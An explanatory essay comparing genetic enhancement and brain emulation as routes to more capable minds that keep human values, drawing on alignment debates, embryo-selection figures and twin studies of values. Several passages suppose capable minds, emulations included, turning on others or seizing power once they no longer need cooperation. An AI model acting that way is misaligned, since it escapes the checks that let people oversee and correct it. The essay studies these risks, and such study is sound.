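# Do genetically enhanced humans or uploaded minds keep human values more reliably?

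## What are the two routes, and what would it mean to keep human values?

Genetic enhancement and brain emulation are two proposed ways to create minds more capable than today's people, starting from human ones. Genetic enhancement means selecting embryos by their genes, or editing those genes, to raise a trait, here intelligence. Brain emulation, often called uploading, means building software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Parents can already buy a test that ranks their embryos by predicted intelligence, though choosing an embryo this way has modest effects. Nobody has raised a strongly enhanced child or emulated a human brain, so any claim about the values of such minds is an inference from existing people, patients and animals.

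The comparison comes mostly from debates about AI, because both routes promise more capable minds without anyone having to design a mind and its motives from scratch. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, described its leaders Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky as wanting humanity to enhance human cognition first, for example by uploading, and to leave AI alignment to the resulting smarter humans. Joe Carlsmith quotes that statement in an essay on how to build very capable AI without losing control of it, and classes both routes as "enhanced human labor". He says they are attractive because human motivations come with the brain by default. He adds that an enhancement becomes much less useful if it warps human values too much, and that he would count an uploaded mind with the wrong motivations as an AI. tsvibt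 (2025) makes a broader case for smarter people in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that problems that allow only one attempt require more foresight, and therefore more brainpower, than problems that allow many.

### Choosing or editing an embryo

The genetic route begins with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), a statistical search of many people's genomes for variants that are more common in those who have a trait, or have more of it. According to *Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, a reference page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, researchers published the first one in 2005 with samples of a few thousand people, and samples now run to hundreds of thousands. These studies find correlations, so a variant they identify may not affect the trait but merely sit near another that does.

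A polygenic score adds the list up. If a person carries $x_j$ copies of variant $j$ (none, one or two) and the GWAS gives that variant a weight $\beta_j$, the score is

$$S = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

The calculation leaves out the environment, as NHGRI's *Polygenic Risk Score (PRS)* stresses for the medical version. For intelligence, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (Wolfram and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.45 between a polygenic score and measured ability, which means the score accounts for about a fifth (0.45 squared) of the differences between people. The score works less well for people of non-European ancestry. Its makers work for Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing.

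The ceiling on any such score is the trait's heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with genetic differences. Researchers have traditionally estimated it from twins. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins who grew up in equally similar homes, genes probably account for the excess. According to MedlinePlus, a heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences account for 70% of the variation in a population, not that genes cause 70% of the trait in any one person. Nearly everybody grows two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero, since most people who have fewer lost one to an accident or disease. A basic drive that all humans share could be just as genetic in origin and still have a heritability of zero.

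To use such a score, a couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads each embryo's genome, and the parents pick an embryo. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen this way in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the gain is small because the embryos are siblings, with only half the genetic variance of the wider population. IQ has a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15 points. If the score's correlation with IQ is 0.45, one SD of score corresponds to roughly 7 IQ points in the population and a little under 5 among siblings. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.5 SDs above the batch average, or about 7 points, and the gap between best and worst is about twice that. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that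 charges about $6,000 to score a couple's embryos, advertises a 14-point gap. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, points out that this is the gap between best and worst, and that one outside analysis put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for US fertility doctors, opposes even the medical use of such scores for now. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) calls the technology unproven and places selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. It also warns that selecting for one trait may change others, because a single gene can affect several traits (pleiotropy).

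Supporters of strong enhancement want far more than 5 or 7 points. The goal in tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is many people 7 SDs above the mean, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. The essay's own calculation gives a gain of about 50 IQ points, well short of that goal. It uses a score that explains about a ninth of the variance in IQ, so that each SD of score adds a third of an SD of IQ, and raises the score by 10 SDs. No living person has a score anywhere near that high, so the calculation assumes that a pattern measured among ordinary people still holds far outside their range.

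Getting there would take heavy editing, or many rounds of selection on cells in a dish, and then producing a cell whose chemical marks on the DNA allow normal development. tsvibt calls that last step the main bottleneck. Editing is still crude. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited embryos in the hope of protecting children against HIV, says that three healthy children resulted, but Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that nobody has independently evaluated them. Zimmer also describes a 2020 experiment in which Dieter Egli and colleagues cut a defective gene for blindness out of human embryos, hoping the embryos would repair the gap using the healthy copy, but only some did. The startups now entering the field, such as Origin Genomics (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*), are aiming at single disease genes.

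Pregnancy and childhood follow. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that it would be 20 to 25 years before an enhanced person born today could work as a researcher. During those years, family, school and friends shape the child's values, as they do any other child's.

### Copying a brain into software

An emulation starts from an adult. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the version that many expect to come first. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it thinly, and record where the neurons and other relevant components lie in each layer and how they connect. They load this into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave, then run it with artificial eyes, ears and limbs, or with a virtual body in a virtual place. The procedure destroys the original brain. Chalmers also considers replacing neurons one at a time with tiny devices,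 and using a scanner fine enough to leave the brain intact, though he doesn't expect one soon.

The summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists three capabilities that brain emulation requires: recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and modelling both digitally. Slices of a frozen brain supply the wiring but not the activity, so the modeller must have recorded the activity earlier or must infer it from what is known of other brains. How much biological detail the model needs is a separate, large question. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

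A working emulation would at first be about as clever as the person it came from. Extra capability would come from running it faster, copying it, or altering it. Altering it would be easy to attempt because it is software, so engineers could read every internal state, change a component, and compare the results.

Whether the emulation would keep a person's values is a separate question from whether it would be conscious or be the same person. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has all his qualities but is still somebody else. Values are qualities in this sense, so an upload could have exactly the same values as the original person even if that person died in the scanner.

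tsvibt sees a basic difference in construction between the routes. An enhanced child has a normal human brain with some changes, whereas the builders of an emulation have to get a whole mind working from nothing. Where their knowledge runs out, they will fill in details by trying what works, and "what works" may have little to do with how a childhood shapes a person. From this tsvibt concludes that emulation carries much the higher risk of distorted values. It is a plausible argument, with no measurement behind it yet.

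### Four layers of values

A person's values are what they care about and act on. The term is broad, so it helps to separate four layers.

Basic drives include hunger, fear, sexual desire, attachment to one's own children and aversion to pain. Temperament is a person's lasting emotional style, including how quickly they become frightened or angry and how much they enjoy company. Empathy is the readiness to feel what happens to other people and to care about it. Learned commitments, such as a religion, a political outlook or a rule against lying, are what people usually mean by "their values".

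A mind could keep one layer of human values and lose another. An emulation might be able to state every principle its original lived by, and argue for each of them well, but feel nothing when a stranger is hurt. An interview about ethics might not reveal that loss. An enhanced child might have ordinary fears, affections and sympathies but join a church that both parents detest. Only a learned commitment would have changed in that case, and parents have long complained of such changes in children who weren't enhanced.

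The two routes also endanger values at different levels. Genes act by building a brain, so editing them can affect a commitment such as honesty only indirectly, through temperament, empathy, general ability and the upbringing that a child with those traits gets. For emulation, tsvibt expects the worst trouble in the subcortical structures, the regions below the cortex that shape drives and emotion. These structures carry much of what people value, and their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so they take more scientific work to model. A team in a hurry to build a mind that solves problems might settle for a rough version of them.

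### Two different tests

An emulation should match the adult it copies. All four layers of that person's values should survive the copying and then last while the software runs. Carlsmith mentions the second requirement only in a footnote, but it is separate from the first, because even a perfect scan would not guarantee that the values last.

An enhanced child has no such original. The child is a new person with no earlier values to lose, so we can ask instead whether the child's values fall within the range that ordinary children grow up to hold, or improve on it. The two tests can give opposite results for what looks like the same outcome. If a cruel man's emulation turns out kind, it has failed to keep his values, however welcome the result, while his enhanced daughter would pass her test by growing up kind.

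For a single child, "within the range" is a weak demand, because the ordinary range includes some dreadful people. The test is useful only for groups, where one can compare proportions. In the discussion under *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a 2026 essay in favour of the biological path, one commenter would accept a group of enhanced people in which 1% were psychopaths, since the others could deal with them, but finds 10% a bit high. The exact threshold is a matter of taste, but comparing proportions is the right approach, and the natural comparison group would be unenhanced siblings. Another participant adds that parents could only shift a child's traits, not determine them, because usable genetic effects account for roughly 20% of the variation and the rest comes from other genes, chance in the womb, culture and the child's own decisions.

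### How much change is too much?

Ordinary children already differ from their parents. Conception reshuffles the parents' genes, which also makes siblings different enough for embryo selection to work, and friends, teachers and events then shape children further. A standard of zero change between generations would rule out having children, so the fair standard for the genetic route is the amount of change that ordinary generations bring.

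Adults change too, so after ten years of running, an emulation should resemble the person its original would have become in that time. If the scan destroyed the brain, no one can observe that older person. A nondestructive scan would leave the original alive, and someone could compare the two.

This yardstick can miss a shift in the population's average. Ordinary children differ from their parents in all directions, and many of those differences cancel out across a population. Enhancement could push thousands of children in the same direction at once, moving the average even if each child stayed well within the normal range. The commenter who would tolerate 1% suggests a remedy for a related worry. If asked to hand the future to ten enhanced clones of themselves, they would edit different variants in each so that no single error affected all ten.

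Besides the size of a change, it also matters whether the person would welcome it. Value drift is a change that the earlier holder of the values would not endorse. Someone raised to despise foreigners who drops the prejudice after working beside a few has changed a great deal, but hasn't drifted in this sense if their younger self, given the same facts and time to think, would have approved. *Positives of a future* makes the same distinction for whole societies, using a deliberately silly example. If humanity were likely to give way to a machine that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles, that would not mean humanity had valued squiggles all along. But if people came to favour squiggles through careful reflection and better understanding, perhaps they would be right.

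A mind with altered values will tend to judge the alteration by its new values, so its approval afterward proves little. Whoever held the values before the change has to be the judge. A person considering an upload can say beforehand which changes they would accept and which they would count as damage. An enhanced child can't be consulted before birth, so only the parents and the society around them can be asked, and they often disagree about what they want the next generation to care about.

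## Why expect a modified human mind to keep human values at all?

Parents who disagree about religion or politics can still expect a child with recognisably human concerns, and nearly always get one. The main argument for trusting genetic enhancement or uploading extends that expectation to altered minds. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, by a writer who posts as kh, makes the argument both for humanity as a whole and for individuals. The version for individuals assumes that a mind's values vary fairly smoothly with its makeup, so a small change to the mind brings a small change in what it cares about. It also assumes that people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values. If both assumptions hold, somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will have pretty good values too.

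kh compares this to archery. People drew the target of "right values" largely around the spot where the human arrows had already landed, so anyone who shoots similar arrows in a similar way has a decent chance of hitting it again. The archer doesn't need to know why the first arrows landed there. That is a big advantage, since nobody has a working theory of how a genome and a childhood turn into a conscience.

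Symbols (not kh's) make the smoothness assumption easier to examine. Let $V(m,u)$ stand for the values of a mind with makeup $m$ and upbringing $u$. Smoothness then means something like

$$|V(m+\Delta m,\ u+\Delta u)-V(m,u)| \le L\,(|\Delta m|+|\Delta u|)$$

where the bars give the size of a difference and $L$ is the most that values can move for each unit of change. Nobody has measured $L$, and researchers have no agreed unit for the distance between two people's values. Without a figure for $L$, the argument gives a reason to prefer small changes but can't tell anyone how small they must be.

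The assumption that people have good values is easier to attack. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, argues that humanity's moral record is so poor that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. But this objection concerns whether human values are worth keeping. Enhancement or uploading could still preserve them perfectly, faults included, and smoothness alone would be enough for that.

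### What each route leaves alone

An enhanced child grows in a womb, depends on adults for years and learns a language from them. The child's body gets hungry, tired and old. Embryo selection only picks among those the parents could have had anyway, and editing for intelligence would mostly swap in gene variants that many ordinary people already carry. kh adds that such children would join existing schools, professions and research traditions, and that voters and politicians have far better intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a crowd of AIs. kh is comparing enhancement with AI, but the point also counts against emulation, because no one has ever looked after an emulated person.

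A perfect emulation would preserve even more, because it would start with the original's memories, friendships and convictions, which a child has yet to acquire. At the moment of copying, $\Delta m$ would be zero in every respect that matters to values, so the similarity argument is stronger for a perfect emulation than for any child. The emulation's body, its surroundings and the material its mind runs on would all be different from the original's.

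One of kh's thought experiments shows why the upload is an awkward case. Suppose you must hand over to a more intelligent successor. It could be you after a linear algebra course, you after gene therapy on a single variant that helps learning, or a novel mind that you train from scratch. kh thinks the novel mind is much the worst choice, at least while people understand little about making minds. An upload is supposed to be you, like the linear algebra student, but its builders have to construct it, like the novel mind. (kh does say, in the discussion below the note, that an uploaded human society would still be a good one.)

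tsvibt ranks emulation well behind enhancement because its builders have to start from nothing, and he expects more value drift from it than even from brain implants or transplanted neurons. Besides the trouble with subcortical structures and improvised details, he points to weak feedback. A test of whether the whole emulation works would be extremely expensive, and engineers testing one component would struggle to know what to compare it with. They could make a large error in $\Delta m$ and not find out.

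Emulations could also change more than genetically enhanced humans, because a programmer can keep adding to a simulated brain, while the skull limits the size of a biological one. kh notes that the current gene pool has a finite number of variants that raise intelligence, which limits genetic enhancement for some time. tsvibt's ranking seems right for the emulations that people are likely to build first, but it depends on those emulations being inaccurate. A faithful, unaltered emulation could well keep human values more reliably than a child with thousands of genetic edits.

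Carlsmith is more hopeful that both enhanced humans and emulations would have human motivations by default, but part of his optimism comes from how he classifies the cases. He counts an emulation with the wrong motivations as an AI, so the remaining emulations have human motivations almost by definition. How many emulations would meet that standard is an open question. He also grants that giving an AI good motivations may prove easier than building an emulation with the right ones, because developers put so much deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motivations.

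### Millidge's case against relying on human nature

kh was replying to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In an essay on enhancing human intelligence, Millidge argues that enhanced humans would pose a harder alignment problem than AI, alignment being the job of getting a capable mind to want what its makers want. He has a large programme in mind, with laboratory-made eggs and sperm, artificial wombs, and selection among millions of embryos. At his rough guess of $100,000 per person, a trillion dollars would produce ten million enhanced people a year, about as many births as China has. The rest of humanity would soon depend on their decisions.

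Millidge begins with people's built-in drives for self-preservation, power, pleasure and status, which often set them against the common good. Clever sociopaths can behave well for years while planning a betrayal, and ordinary people sometimes do the same. Wealth and power tend to corrupt people who were decent without them. Each child also turns out differently. A company with one well-behaved AI can copy it exactly, but anyone enhancing ten million children has to succeed with each one separately. They also can't select genetic variants for good character, because that would require knowing in fine detail how genes affect personality, and each experiment would take about twenty years.

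Some of this applies only to genetic enhancement. An emulation can be copied, so its makers could start with an adult who has proven to be decent. Millidge's objections that nobody can monitor a human mind or restore it to an earlier state are also much weaker when the mind is software.

The point about corruption applies to both enhancement and uploading, and the similarity argument doesn't account for it. A politician who becomes corrupt in office has the same genome and childhood as before, but their circumstances have changed, and $V(m,u)$ has no term for circumstances. Carlsmith thinks people are comfortable with human motives largely because society limits what any one person can do. There is little historical evidence that people routinely turn down a takeover that is likely to succeed, so he would not assume that enhanced humans or emulations are safe once they have that option.

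People disagree about how far decent behaviour depends on limits such as needing other people's cooperation. In a debate published with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one participant argues that the economy works only because few people, perhaps 1%, would lie and steal whenever they could get away with it. Another replies that most people are mainly selfish beyond family and friends, but that fear of exposure and the wish to keep trading would hold society together anyway. If the second is right, a mind that no longer needs anyone's cooperation could stop behaving well without any change in its values.

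tsvibt's answer is to keep power spread out. In his essay on existential risk, tsvibt says that moral majorities usually restrain the people who deviate, and that enhancement would strengthen the majority if it were widely available. A small group with exclusive access could escape that restraint, or begin to deviate because it had escaped. He expects uptake to be slow and visible, with some parents only reducing disease risk and others adding a few IQ points, so that society ends up with a continuum of ability and no separate caste. Ten million enhanced births a year from one programme would be a different situation.

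### From small changes to 7 SDs

The smoothness assumption is hard to doubt for very small changes. Siblings differ at a great many places in the genome, and they nearly always have recognisably human values. An embryo with a predicted advantage of 5 IQ points is within the normal range of variation between siblings.

Whether 7 SDs is a large change depends on what one measures. Suppose, for simplicity, that 10,000 variants of equal effect influence intelligence, and that each is as common as its alternative. An average person then carries 10,000 of a possible 20,000 helpful copies, and the SD of this score is about 71 copies. In tsvibt's calculation, each SD of score adds about a third of an SD of IQ, so 7 SDs of IQ would take 21 SDs of score, or roughly 1,500 extra copies. Two random strangers differ by about 7,500 copies across the same variants. By this measure, they differ about five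 times as much as the enhanced child differs from the child the same embryo would otherwise have become.

The count doesn't reflect the direction of the differences. Differences between strangers mostly cancel out, while these edits all push the same way, to a total that no living person has. Millidge warns that forecasts of this kind assume the effects of variants add up, which becomes less safe as selection gets stronger. More data won't help much, because extreme cases are so rare. If intelligence follows a normal curve, a world of 8 billion people has about 250,000 who are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 2,300 above 5, and eight above 6, which is too few to show what happens to values at that level even if researchers could find them.

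Upbringing would change too, even in an ordinary home. A child who overtakes both parents at six has a different childhood from theirs, so $\Delta u$ grows along with $\Delta m$.

tsvibt stops at 7 SDs for a related reason. Changing the process that creates humans carries many risks, and he considers anything beyond the level he thinks necessary an unneeded gamble. He is also warier of editing personality than of editing intelligence, since parents would be "messing with values" they don't understand, though he would probably accept small shifts within the normal range. Another commenter, who was happy to hand the future to ten enhanced clones, had gains of only 2 to 4 SDs in mind. That commenter also suggests a way to look for trouble in existing people. If high intelligence makes goals develop strangely, the oddities should appear most in values that emerge at puberty, so researchers could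 check whether puberty changes very bright teenagers in unusual ways. It is a cheap idea and worth trying, although it could only reach the levels of intelligence that teenagers already have.

A more general argument gives reason to doubt smoothness far from the starting point. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases it from Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of AI: knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in a different setting. This applies to human minds too, since natural selection produced them. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to enhance people before it attempts alignment, so presumably they think the argument is weaker for minds close to ours. kh's smoothness assumption would explain why, but it doesn't specify how far a mind can change before we should stop expecting it to keep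 human values.

*An even deeper atheism*, a January 2024 essay by Carlsmith, argues that even a small shift in values can matter a great deal if the person who has it becomes powerful enough. Moral systems that agree about everyday cases can disagree about extreme ones. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would both give to charity. With unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life. Carlsmith calls the hope that all humans would converge after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended, though he expects that a great many people would do far better with such power than an alien machine would.

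The danger is smaller for values that limit conduct. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the example of two honest people, Bob and Sally, whose ideas of honesty differ slightly in bizarre hypothetical cases. Anyone who trusts Sally not to lie in an unusual situation can probably trust Bob too. Trusting either of them to redesign the universe around a personal idea of the good is much riskier. Small errors in copying or editing a mind should therefore do less harm to a rule such as "don't seize power" than to a vision of the best possible future.

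### Does moral history show drift or learning?

Millidge next argues that human values have changed even without enhancement. Today's values differ greatly from those of almost every past society, and many of our ancestors would see our way of life as a collapse. We see the change as progress, but a machine that had misunderstood human values wouldn't think its own values were mistaken either. Millidge calls the claim that people have been reflecting and improving all along "unfalsifiable", because nobody can rerun history and there is no neutral standard to judge by. If whatever future humans come to value is right simply because they value it, he sees no reason not to say the same of AIs.

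tsvibt reads history more kindly. He cites centuries of better health, more leisure, less war and more liberty as evidence that societies aim more toward good as they grow richer. He also thinks values depend on understanding, so that more brainpower should help to improve them. Much of his list, however, concerns getting things that people already wanted. A medieval farmer needed no new values to welcome a child's recovery from smallpox. The list shows growing power over the world more clearly than it shows moral learning.

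Moral history contains both learning and drift, if we judge changes by whether earlier people would endorse them. The end of witch executions looks like learning. Courts stopped them partly because educated people stopped believing that witches could ruin a harvest, and a judge who cared about justice had reason to welcome the correction. Millidge writes of past societies judging us "by their lights", but people within those societies disagreed about slavery. Enslaved people already objected to their own enslavement, and abolition didn't require them to change their view. The decline of religious duty is harder to defend in this way. A devout villager from 1300 might hear every modern argument and still think that we had lost what mattered most.

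kh offers a fairer way to judge a strange future than a glance at the result. In kh's earlier note *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, the judge goes through that world's decisions in the order people made them, hears the arguments, and becomes clever enough to follow them. What looked like nonsense might then make sense. But kh also expects that two long, separate reflections, even by the same person, would end up finding each other silly. A change could pass the test for one careful judge and fail it for another, so Millidge's complaint about the missing yardstick survives.

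The historical argument is weaker evidence against enhancement than it first appears. Most of the change Millidge has in mind happened far too fast for genetic evolution to explain, and it mainly affected learned commitments. Fear, hunger and love of one's children look much the same in the oldest literature as they do today. Unenhanced children will also keep changing their commitments, so such change doesn't count against enhanced children in particular.

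Some moral change happens because older people die and younger people take over. Emulation could interrupt this process, since an emulated adult need not die. If past moral change was mostly drift, a population of long-lived emulations would be useful because it would slow it, but if the change was mostly learning, such a population in 1700 might have stopped the learning at that point.

### If values are cultural

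Millidge's last argument is that selflessness, fairness and the other morals people would want to give an AI are mostly cultural. Societies developed these morals because cooperation is useful, and pass them on through language, often against people's selfish wishes. If so, a human brain has no special access to them. He points out that language models already have a strong grasp of contemporary morality and can apply it to fairly new cases.

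Understanding a moral rule is different from caring about it. A sociopath can explain why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to commit it. If Millidge is right, culture supplies much of the content of morality, but that doesn't show where the motive to follow it comes from. He accepts that human values must come at least partly from innate rewards. These probably include the drives and sympathies that make a child care about a parent's disappointment.

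The cultural view therefore supports both routes, but in different ways. An emulated adult has already learned the culture, but the scan would have to capture how decades of learning changed the brain's connections. The emulation would also need the emotional machinery that gives those lessons their force.

An enhanced child should have the biological machinery for human values, provided the edits leave temperament and empathy roughly intact, but must still learn the culture from scratch. Millidge observes that people notice when a lesson serves the teacher's interests and often conclude the opposite. A very intelligent child would presumably notice sooner. Twin and adoption studies can measure how strongly upbringing shapes values in existing families, but kh and Millidge picture different upbringings. kh expects enhanced children to grow up in many different families, schools and countries.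 Millidge's plan is to produce ten million babies a year in artificial wombs, and the only provisions it mentions for raising them are food, shelter and education.

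## How much of a person's values comes from genes, and how much from upbringing?

In *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, children agreed with their own mother about moral dilemmas 71.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% when the researchers paired mothers and children at random. The mothers may have taught their children how to think about such cases, but they also passed on half their genes. Comparing mothers with the children they are raising cannot separate the two influences.

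### How researchers separate genes from upbringing

Twin comparisons, the usual source of heritability estimates, offer a way round the problem. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people and identical twins share them all, so researchers can divide the differences in a trait into three shares. One is the heritability ($a^2$). Another is the shared environment ($c^2$), meaning everything apart from genes that makes twins alike. The remainder, the non-shared environment ($e^2$), is whatever makes identical twins differ. If $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest model gives

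$$a^2 = 2(r_{MZ}-r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ}-r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1-r_{MZ}$$

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, measured how much German children cared about conformity. The correlation was 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins of the same sex. By the formulas above, genes account for 36% of the differences, the shared environment for 4% and everything else for 60%. The paper's fuller model, which also uses the parents' answers, gives 27%, 11% and 62%.

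"Everything else" includes a friend or teacher that only one twin had, chance events in brain development, and measurement error in the questionnaire.

Adoption studies provide a separate check on twin estimates, because an adopted child is raised by one set of parents and inherits genes from another. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, if children pick up culture from their parents at the same rate as they inherit genes, researchers can't tell the two apart without data on such families. Twin studies will also overestimate the influence of genes if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and overestimate the influence of the home if parents married partly because they had similar values.

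These shares, like the heritability of leg number, describe only differences between people. On a scale from 1 to 6, the children in the German study rated benevolence (caring for the people around them) at about 4.8 on average and power at about 2.4. Their mothers gave nearly the same ratings. Genes accounted for 40% of the differences in benevolence, which helps explain why one child scored 4 and another 5.5, but not why the average was 4.8 rather than 2.

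### Personal values and moral judgments

Most twin research on values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that recur across many countries. They lie along two dimensions, one running from concern for others to the pursuit of one's own power and success, and the other from openness to change to a preference for tradition, security and conformity. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam's review of all published twin studies, reports significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared family environment generally mattered less, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

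The German study is especially useful because it included parents. Kandler and colleagues analysed 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, along with 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Everyone read short descriptions of people and rated how similar they were to each one. Genes accounted for an average of 26% of the differences between children across eight values, or 37% after correction for error in the questionnaire. The figure was 44% for the two broad dimensions. What parents passed on other than through genes accounted for about 1%.

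That 1% covers only the parental influence that makes twins resemble their parents and each other, so it doesn't rule out other kinds. If a mother's strictness makes one twin obedient and the other rebellious, the model counts the effect as non-shared. Genes and upbringing can also overlap, as when parents who dislike novelty pass on their genes and raise their children in a quiet, traditional town. Kandler and colleagues estimated this overlap separately and found it small on average, though it reached 5% for the value of power.

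The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Achievement was the most heritable value among the German children, at 47%, but *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a study of 695 Australian twins, attributes differences in achievement to the environment alone. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to sort picture stickers by how important each was to them. Genes accounted for 29% to 47% of the differences in three groups of values, but none of the differences in openness to change. Only 62 of the pairs were identical, and estimates from so few twins can vary widely by chance.

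Researchers took longer to reach a clear answer about moral judgment. According to moral foundations theory, people's moral concerns rest on at least five separate traits, including care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and a sense of purity. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested Australian twins and found that scores on these foundations were neither heritable nor stable. Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, replied that the team's first questionnaire was too short and too poor to measure anything. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) then found consistent genetic influence on how people respond to moral dilemmas. Zakharin and Bates (2022) combined two twin samples totaling 2,020 people and estimated heritability at 49% for concern about care and fairness and 66% for concern about loyalty, authority and purity. They could not establish whether each foundation has its own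 genetic basis, partly because they too had to use shortened questionnaires.

Genes also seem to influence how selfishly people apply their principles. In *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022) studied 610 pairs of Norwegian twins with an average age of 65. They separated a principled sensitivity to injustice, which is the same whoever suffers, from an opportunistic kind, seen in people who are quick to feel wronged but slow to see that they have wronged others. Heritability was 45% for the principled kind and 69% for the opportunistic kind. Like Zakharin and Bates's figures, these are estimates for an underlying trait, with much of the noise from individual questions removed, so they should be higher than estimates from raw questionnaire scores. The ordinary human gene pool contains some variants that favour fairness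 and others that favour self-serving morality.

Utilitarian thinking shows a similar split. A 2025 study of Australian twins by Timothy Bates found heritability of 58% for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42% for being willing to harm some people for a greater good (reported in Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*). The genetic influences on the two were largely independent. *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, a meta-analysis of twin studies, also found a split in empathy, with heritability of 48.3% for sharing other people's emotions but only 26.9% for understanding them.

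### Religion, politics and leaving home

Upbringing has a much clearer effect on religion. In a long-running twin study by Button and colleagues, which Uzefovsky and colleagues summarise, the shared environment accounted for 44% of the differences in religious values in adolescence and 37% in young adulthood, while the share due to genes rose from 29% to 41%. Upbringing seems to affect temperament less. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, reports that Eaves and colleagues found "no trace" of a shared environment in four personality measures.

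The genetic influence on political attitudes changes more sharply with age. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found no genetic influence during childhood or adolescence. The influence of the family and other shared surroundings grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, genes had a sizeable influence on the attitudes of people who had left their parents' home, and this influence stayed stable through adult life. The study followed the same twins only through childhood and adolescence and used a separate set of adults for the later ages, so some of the jump could reflect a difference between generations.

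The change probably happens because adults can choose whom they spend time with. A 15-year-old with a taste for novelty may still repeat their family's opinions, but by 25 the same person has picked friends, a city and a newspaper that suit that taste, and their opinions follow. This would also explain why genes already affect general values at age 7 but don't affect political attitudes until adulthood, since a child can like adventure long before forming their own political views.

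Genes and environment both help to keep a person's political ideology stable, but changes in it come largely from the environment, according to Dolan (2024) in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*. Kandler, Instinske and Bell studied 1,440 German families and found that the household strongly shaped attitudes to conformity, while the wish for some groups to dominate others depended more on experience outside the home, according to PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently*.

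Together, these studies give a rough estimate of how much values change in an ordinary generation, which can be compared with the change in an enhanced child. In the German families, a parent's and a child's ratings of the same value mostly correlated at between 0.05 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, a parent's score accounts for only 4% of the variation among children. Some of the gap comes from age, since children rate fun more highly than their parents do, and some comes from questionnaire error. Still, parents who hope an enhanced child will rank loyalty, freedom and success in the same order as they do are hoping for a closer match than ordinary parents get.

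### What nearly everyone shares

The German children and their parents had different priorities, but both groups ranked power last. In both groups, people who valued conformity also tended to value security and to care less about excitement. Other researchers have found similar patterns in many countries. These shared patterns probably come both from inborn drives and from problems that every society has to solve, such as getting people to cooperate.

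Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed how the inborn part of a person's values might work. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and, on his account, makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts out with random settings and learns nearly everything from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in some detail. Some of these circuits make food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. Others make up what Byrnes calls social instincts, which give rise to compassion, friendship, a sense of justice and spite.

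The steering circuits influence the cortex through reward, a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought led to it. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives a deliberately oversimplified example comparing a person with a squirrel. Both have a cortex that learns in roughly the same way, but the person's brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. After a few years of learning, they care about very different things.

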